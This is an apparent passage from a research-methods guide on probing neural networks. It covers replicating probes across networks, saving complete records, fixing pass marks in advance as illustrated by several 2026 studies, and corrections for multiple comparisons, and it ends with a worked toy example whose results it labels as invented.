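A researcher who trains 100 probes on one network and treats them as independent will report a standard error of 0.1 points, but the true standard error for a claim about networks of this kind is 4.0 points. Training one probe on each of five networks reduces it to 1.8 points with only five probes.

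Probe scores also vary with how the data is split. If all the networks share one split that happens to raise the scores, adding more networks won't correct for it. A reasonable small design uses five networks, three splits and three probe seeds, for a total of 45 probes. The researcher averages the nine scores for each network and reports the spread of the five averages.

Reblitz-Richardson varied only the split and the probe's seed, so the onset dates of a retrained model could fall outside the reported range.

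Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds treats differences between runs as noise, although runs can fall into distinct groups when an ability is just emerging. If three networks learn a task at step 3,000 and two at step 8,000, the average is step 5,000, when none of them learned it. Plotting each network separately avoids this problem.

### What to save

Many of these problems are hard or impossible to resolve later if the researcher keeps only summary scores.

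| What to save | Why |
| --- | --- |
| The data generator, its settings and the labels | Without the program behind the OLMo-2 summaries, nobody can check how Ravulapalli and Chadha's prompts were built |
| An identifier for every item | Researchers can follow the same item across checkpoints and networks |
| A hash of each checkpoint's weights | Two checkpoint names may refer to identical weights |
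| The layer-selection rule and every layer's score | Readers can see whether luck inflated the chosen score |
| The probe's and the network's predictions for every item, with their output scores | An undisclosed subset of 20 examples shows up as missing rows |
| Separate seeds for the network, split, probe and random controls | "Ten seeds" could mean ten probes on one network |
| Software versions, numerical precision and GPU type | Laubrock found that the GPU type alone changed a model's scores |
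| Failed and excluded runs, with the reasons | Leaving out unstable runs makes training look more reliable than it is |

If the researcher trained the network, the record should also include the training data in its exact order. Van der Wal and colleagues released the ordered data for every seed.

These records need little storage. If a study tests 400 items at each of 24 layers in 154 checkpoints and saves 25 four-byte output scores for each prediction, the file takes about 150 megabytes.

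Before publishing, the researcher can give the saved folder to someone outside the project and ask them to recompute one reported number on a different computer. If that person has to ask which examples to use or how to choose the layer, the record is incomplete.

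## Studies that fixed their pass marks in advance, and a full protocol

Other people can recompute a result from complete records, but they need a dated plan to check whether the researcher picked the pass mark before seeing the score. Several studies from 2026 published their plans along with the checks that failed, so we can see how gates work in practice.

### Four gates in one study

Ghosh and colleagues tested five language models on six sets of questions, which gave 30 settings, and committed to four gates in advance.

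| Gate | Pass mark | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic grading | Agrees with a human on 95% of 200 answers | 97.5%, passed |
| Stated confidence | Rank correlation of at least 0.60 between three ways of asking | 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, failed |
| Probe | Four conditions, described below | 24 of 28 settings passed |
| Base model against chat model | Usable confidence from both on the same questions | No usable questions, comparison not run |

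The grading gate passed only because agreement was averaged across the graders. The grader for symbolic mathematics agreed with the human on 90% of its answers and would have failed on its own. A separate pass mark for each grader would have revealed that failure.

To pass the gate, a probe had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.65, beat the text baseline, and score higher than 20 label shuffles. A separate probe on the embedding of the prompt's last token also had to score between 0.40 and 0.60. For the 7-billion-parameter base model on the hardest mathematics questions, this separate probe scored 0.634, so the researchers dropped that setting.

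The last token may have leaked information, because the base model received the raw question while the other models received a fixed chat format. But chance could also explain the failure. With 100 balanced questions, a probe that has learned nothing scores outside the allowed range about 8% of the time, so the chance of at least one such failure across the base model's six settings is roughly 40%. Dropping the setting was still right, because the researchers had written the rule before they knew which setting it would remove.

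Three other settings failed the probe gate, and two more had too few usable answers for a probe. The smallest model's probe on hard mathematics questions passed but shouldn't have. It qualified on 16 questions, then scored an AUROC of 0.33 on 12 test questions, a result Ghosh and colleagues tell readers to treat as noise. A minimum sample size in the gate would have excluded this probe.

The last gate stopped a comparison between the base model and its chat version. When asked to choose among five confidence labels, the base model used essentially only "certain" and "no idea", but the plan required at least three different values. Without this rule, the analysis would have reported a rate of 0.0%, which could be mistaken for a finding.

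The planned test of the main claim used five depths. Probes became useful 13.6 percentage points of depth later for reasoning than for recall, and the test passed. In their own audit, the researchers called the result fragile because a permutation test gave p = 0.052. They then probed 21 depths and found a gap of 21.3 points, with p = 0.004. They label this a follow-up designed after the first result. It reused the same model answers, so it isn't an independent replication.

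### Probes that didn't train

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined probes that read a model's final answer while the model is still writing its reasoning. Such a probe might detect that the model has decided, or only that it is about to write that option's name. To distinguish these possibilities, they trained one probe for the final answer and another for the option named next, at positions where those options differ.

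On a synthetic logic task, the probes on Qwen3.5-4B identified the next-named option 96.6% of the time (baseline 23.4%) and the final answer 22.1% of the time (baseline 18.6%). On multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-8B, the final-answer probe did better than the next-named-option probe, beating its baseline by 63 points compared with 23. The researchers planned to run both models on both tasks to find out whether the model or the task caused the reversal.

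| Model | Synthetic logic | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2 of 12 pilot probes passed the training check; main probe not run | 11 of 12 passed; main probe run later as exploratory |
| Qwen3-8B | Main probes run; one failed to train at each layer; no accuracies computed | Result already known |

The training check required each pilot probe for the next-named option to lower its training loss. When only 2 of 12 did so on the logic task, Han and colleagues ended that part of the study without changing any settings. With Qwen3-8B they reached the main probes, but at each layer one probe finished training with a higher loss than it started with. They considered scoring the probes anyway and reporting the check without enforcing it, but decided against it because nobody could have interpreted accuracies from probes that had barely trained.

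After the pilot failed for Qwen3.5-4B on multiple choice, they wrote a new protocol, ran the main probe under it, and labelled the result exploratory. The paper still reports the original failure. At the earlier of two layers, the final answer was again easier to read, by 35.6 points. At the later layer the gap was 10.8 points, but that average includes one probe that hadn't trained properly.

Requiring all 12 probes to pass is strict, because even if a sound probe passes 97% of the time, all 12 will pass only 69% of the time. A result of 11 out of 12 is therefore little reason for concern, though 2 out of 12 is clearly a problem. The researchers could have allowed one failure, but only by writing that into the plan before the pilot.

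As a result, they can't say whether the model or the task reversed the order. They also note that a probe that fails to train is no evidence that the information is missing.

They handled another negative result better. Before interpreting a probe that found no early answer in Qwen3.5-4B, they planted the answer in the activations and checked whether the probe could find it. Their first design failed this test. After one redesign, the probe recovered 88.2% of answers planted at a tenth of the full strength. They then looked at the unaltered activations, where the probe scored 26.6% against a chance level of 25%. The probe would therefore have found a signal like the planted one, though the model could store the answer in another form.

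Han and colleagues call their analyses pre-specified rather than preregistered because they kept their plan in an internal record that isn't public. This means outsiders can't check the dates.

### Pass marks that can't fail

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four numerical pass marks for claiming to have explained a whole network, a transformer with 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets. McCann described the network's mechanism, then repeated the comparison on four networks trained from other seeds.

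| What is compared | Pass mark | Described network | Four other networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs and description (KL divergence, a distance between probabilities) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 3 pass |
| Weights and description (largest mean squared difference) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing a component | correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
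| Predicted and measured effects of removing a component | correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 | same measurement as above |

The network missed the pass mark for outputs by a factor of 1.74. McCann reported this as a near-miss and did not change the pass mark. To show how small the miss was, he also scored a deliberately damaged copy of the network, which did almost 1,000 times worse than the original.

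The described network was bound to meet the other three bars. McCann's description is the network's own weights with labels attached, so the weights match exactly. The predicted effects equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors. McCann says these passes are only checks of the code.

His original plan used a different prediction method, whose correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. He had a good reason to replace it, because it works poorly on fully trained networks. But every network would have failed under the original method, and the replacement made failure impossible. A plan therefore has to fix the measurement method as well as the pass mark.

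Simulations can also show that a pass mark is too low. *Before the Choice* used pairs of problems with opposite correct answers and planned to compare how often a probe got both right with 25%, the rate expected from two coin flips. In simulations, a probe with no information could reach 50% by always giving opposite answers to the two problems. Before collecting the data, the study switched to accuracy on single problems, with a baseline of 50%. The probe's score of 52.1% was not significantly above that baseline (p = 0.18), but it might have passed under the old rule.

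*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports on a replication of a model that predicts its environment, in which faulty gates caused more of the investigated gate failures than faulty runs did. It is therefore worth testing each gate on one example that should pass and one that should fail.

### A signed plan

The strictest safeguards are in a study that doesn't use probes. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a language model a fictional biography changes how it writes code. The team's earlier attempts had gone wrong. In one, they signed the plan on the same day they collected the data. In another, they ran the experiment on six models instead of the planned two. A test version of the code also produced fake data that matched the expected result, and the analysis script would have treated it as real.

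They responded with five gates:

- The list of models had to match a locked file.
- The plan had to be complete, its file hashes had to match the live files, and the lead researcher had to have signed it at least 24 hours earlier.
- The tasks had to be neither too easy nor too hard.
- The number of runs had to follow from a measurement of how much the answers varied.
- During collection, the settings stayed locked and nobody read the answers.

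An AI agent ran the experiment. According to its log, it made no model calls until the plan was signed, and it stopped again when a setting didn't match the plan.

The difficulty gate failed because the two models already passed 92% and 97% of the tests without a biography, which left little room for improvement. Before the main run, Salomon and colleagues signed an amendment that kept the tasks but dropped correctness as a main outcome.

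Hashes show that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that its contents are right. After the run, the researchers found that one of the 12 prompts contained notes about its hidden tests. Similarly, fixing an analysis in advance prevents researchers from choosing it to suit the result, but doesn't make it correct. The planned analysis had a more serious weakness than the prompt. It found that the biographies affected the two models' correctness differently, with a p-value of 0.00000004, but the p-value was 0.12 when the researchers treated the 12 tasks as the independent units instead.

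They also acknowledge that readers can't verify the signature from the published files alone. Depositing the plan's hash with a public registry would fix this.

### Are fixed pass marks worth the trouble?

Thresholds are partly arbitrary, and they can change the results substantially. If Ghosh and colleagues had required an AUROC of 0.75 instead of 0.65, 19 settings would have passed instead of 24. The five lost settings include all four with grade-school arithmetic questions, where the probes became useful late. With the rest of the analysis unchanged, the gap between reasoning and recall would have shrunk from 21.3 to 8.8 points. Readers can calculate this only because the paper publishes the scores for every setting that passed.

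Researchers should therefore report how far each result is from its pass mark and how the conclusion changes with other marks. *Explanation Multiplicity* multiplied all of its thresholds by factors from 0.5 to 2, and its summary figure stayed between 0.723 and 0.745, so the exact thresholds hardly affect that figure.

Gates can also discard effects that are real but weak. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.62 would reach a pass mark of 0.65 on 100 balanced questions only about 30% of the time. When it did pass, the published score would be too high, since any passing score is at least 0.65. Running the gate on one set of questions and reporting the score from another helps, as does publishing estimates with intervals for the settings that failed.

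A failed gate shouldn't count as evidence against an effect either. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) mark a prediction as unscoreable when the measurement isn't valid. They trained small language models that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and lost this ability later in the same run. To test the cause, they edited the training text to weaken the evidence for the pronoun rule. One edit also damaged unrelated abilities in two of three runs, so they voided its behavioural result, even though that result agreed with their prediction. They counted a different prediction as failed when it missed its pass mark by 0.008.

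Fixing a plan in advance doesn't have to take away the freedom that exploration needs. Salomon and colleagues included a research librarian as a control and expected little from it. One model introduced itself as a librarian in 55 of 60 answers and wrote no code in 12. This was the most interesting result in the paper, and nobody had planned to measure it. The researchers labelled it exploratory and suggested a new study to test it. McCann likewise looked into why his results had missed his pass marks, and found that separately trained networks use differently rotated axes for much the same information.

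This freedom requires only labels, but researchers may be tempted to drop them once a result looks good. That temptation is easier to resist if the plan already states what happens after a failure. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) worded its claims for each possible outcome in advance. All three gates in its first stage failed, and those failures determined the design of the next stage. The plan in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) allowed up to four listed estimators. All of them failed a preliminary check, so the researchers didn't run the test. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that two of its rules stopped work that the researchers would have preferred to continue.

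Full gates are probably too much for a first look at a new idea. They become worthwhile when a result will support a public claim or an expensive next stage.

### 480 chances to be wrong

A fixed pass mark gives much less protection against false positives if the researcher applies it hundreds of times. Suppose a researcher probes all 24 layers of a model at 20 checkpoints and tests each of the 480 scores at the 5% level. Even if the activations contain nothing about the property, about 24 tests will be significant by chance (480 × 0.05).

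These false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring layers and checkpoints have similar activations, so one study might have two and another 80. A cluster can be more convincing than scattered errors because it looks like a region of the network where the property emerges.

The simplest solution is to plan a single test. Braun combines the layers into one preregistered number, so no correction for multiple testing is needed. If the claim needs all 480 tests, several corrections are available.

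| Correction | Rule for 480 tests | What it limits to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni | Every p-value must be at most 0.05/480, or about 0.0001 | The chance of any false positive |
| Holm | The smallest must be at most 0.05/480, the next 0.05/479, and so on; stop at the first failure | The chance of any false positive |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/480, and accept the k smallest | The expected share of false positives among the findings |
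| Highest shuffled score | Shuffle the labels, refit all 480 probes, keep the best score, and repeat; a real score must beat 95% of these | The chance of any false positive |

Holm is never worse than Bonferroni at finding real effects. Benjamini–Hochberg finds more, which makes it useful for deciding where to look next, but its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related. Comparing scores with the highest shuffled score seems the best choice for most probing studies because it accounts for the similarity between layers. Each shuffle has to use the same new labels at every layer and checkpoint.

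The number of shuffles also limits how small a p-value can be. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which is too high even for a correction over two tests. A Bonferroni correction over 480 tests needs at least 9,599 shuffles. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used 500 random comparisons, so its smallest possible p-value was about 0.002, low enough for a Holm correction over its eight tests. The highest-score method works with 999 shuffles but requires nearly 480,000 probe fits. Braun's method reduces the computation for probes fitted by linear regression, but not for logistic probes. It computes one matrix per layer and data split, after which each shuffle takes a single multiplication, so 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

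Researchers also have to group their tests before they see the results. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a study of protein models, fixed 57 tests in four groups and treated the curves across layers as descriptive only. *CacheScope* (2026) kept its four planned hypotheses separate from 77 exploratory comparisons. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) corrected over 290 tests but reports choosing them after seeing the results, so the correction can't account for the earlier choices. The paper also treats training seeds, not checkpoints, as the units of replication.

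No correction helps with a surface cue, which can make all 480 results significant.

### The whole sequence on the toy network

All the results in this example are invented. The researcher wants to show that six-layer transformers trained on running totals modulo 7 compute the total in a middle layer and use it to produce their answers. The researcher divides the 2,401 sequences of four numbers into 1,441 for training, 480 for validation and 480 for testing, then publishes a hash of the plan.

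| Step | Pass mark | Invented result | If it fails | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | Two scripts agree on all 2,800 sequences of up to four numbers, and the tests catch labels shifted on purpose | Full agreement, shift caught | Correct the scripts and train nothing | Both scripts, the labels and their hash |
| Pilot | The probe recovers a planted total on at least 99% of sequences and scores below 20% with shuffled labels | 100% and 15% | Fix the code and repeat the pilot | Pilot results, kept apart from the main ones |
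| Competence | At most 3 errors on the 480 test sequences | 1 error | Train for up to 20,000 more steps, then stop | The output scores for every sequence |
| Probe and controls | At least 90% accuracy, and 30 points above every control | 94%, best control 38% | Report the failure and skip the intervention | Every layer's and control's score |
| Intervention | The predicted new total in at least 80% of trials, and in at most 5% with random changes of equal size | 46% and 2% | Drop the claim that the network uses the total | The output of every trial |
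| New seeds | At least 4 of 5 new networks pass the competence and probe gates | 5 of 5 | Limit the claim to the first network | All five networks, including failures |

The competence mark of three errors keeps the lower end of the 95% interval above 98%. The researcher probes the first layer where validation accuracy reaches 90%, which is layer 3 in this network. The plan excludes the last layer because the network's output step already reads the total from it linearly. The controls are a classifier given how often each number occurs (21%), probes on untrained networks (23%), and a probe for the changed rule that swaps 1s and 2s (38%).

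Probing six layers at 20 checkpoints also gives 120 scores. The planned test uses only one of them, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The researcher publishes the rest as a description of training and makes no claims about individual points on the curves.

The original claim fails the plan's intervention test. When the researcher changes the total along the probe's direction at layer 3, the network outputs the predicted new total in 46% of trials and the old total in another 49%. Random changes produce the predicted total in only 2% of trials, so the direction has some effect. A later layer may be adding up the inputs again, but the researcher didn't test that.

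At this point, the researcher could easily lower the mark to 40% or move the test to another layer. When they try every layer, the intervention works in 83% of trials at layer 4. They report that result as exploratory because they picked the layer after seeing the scores. To confirm it, they would have to write down a pass mark for layer 4 and then train more networks to test it on.

Under the plan, the researcher can still take the last step for the part of the claim that survived. The researcher trains five new networks and uses the same rule to choose a layer in each. The probes score between 91% and 97%, and all five networks pass. The researcher also repeats the intervention, without a pass mark, and reports success rates from 31% to 58%.

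The original claim was that these networks compute the running total in a middle layer and use it to produce their answers. The published claim is only that, in six networks, a linear probe recovered the running total from a middle layer far more accurately than any control did, and that changing the total along the probe's direction often changed the answer as predicted. This did not happen often enough to establish that the networks rely on the total.
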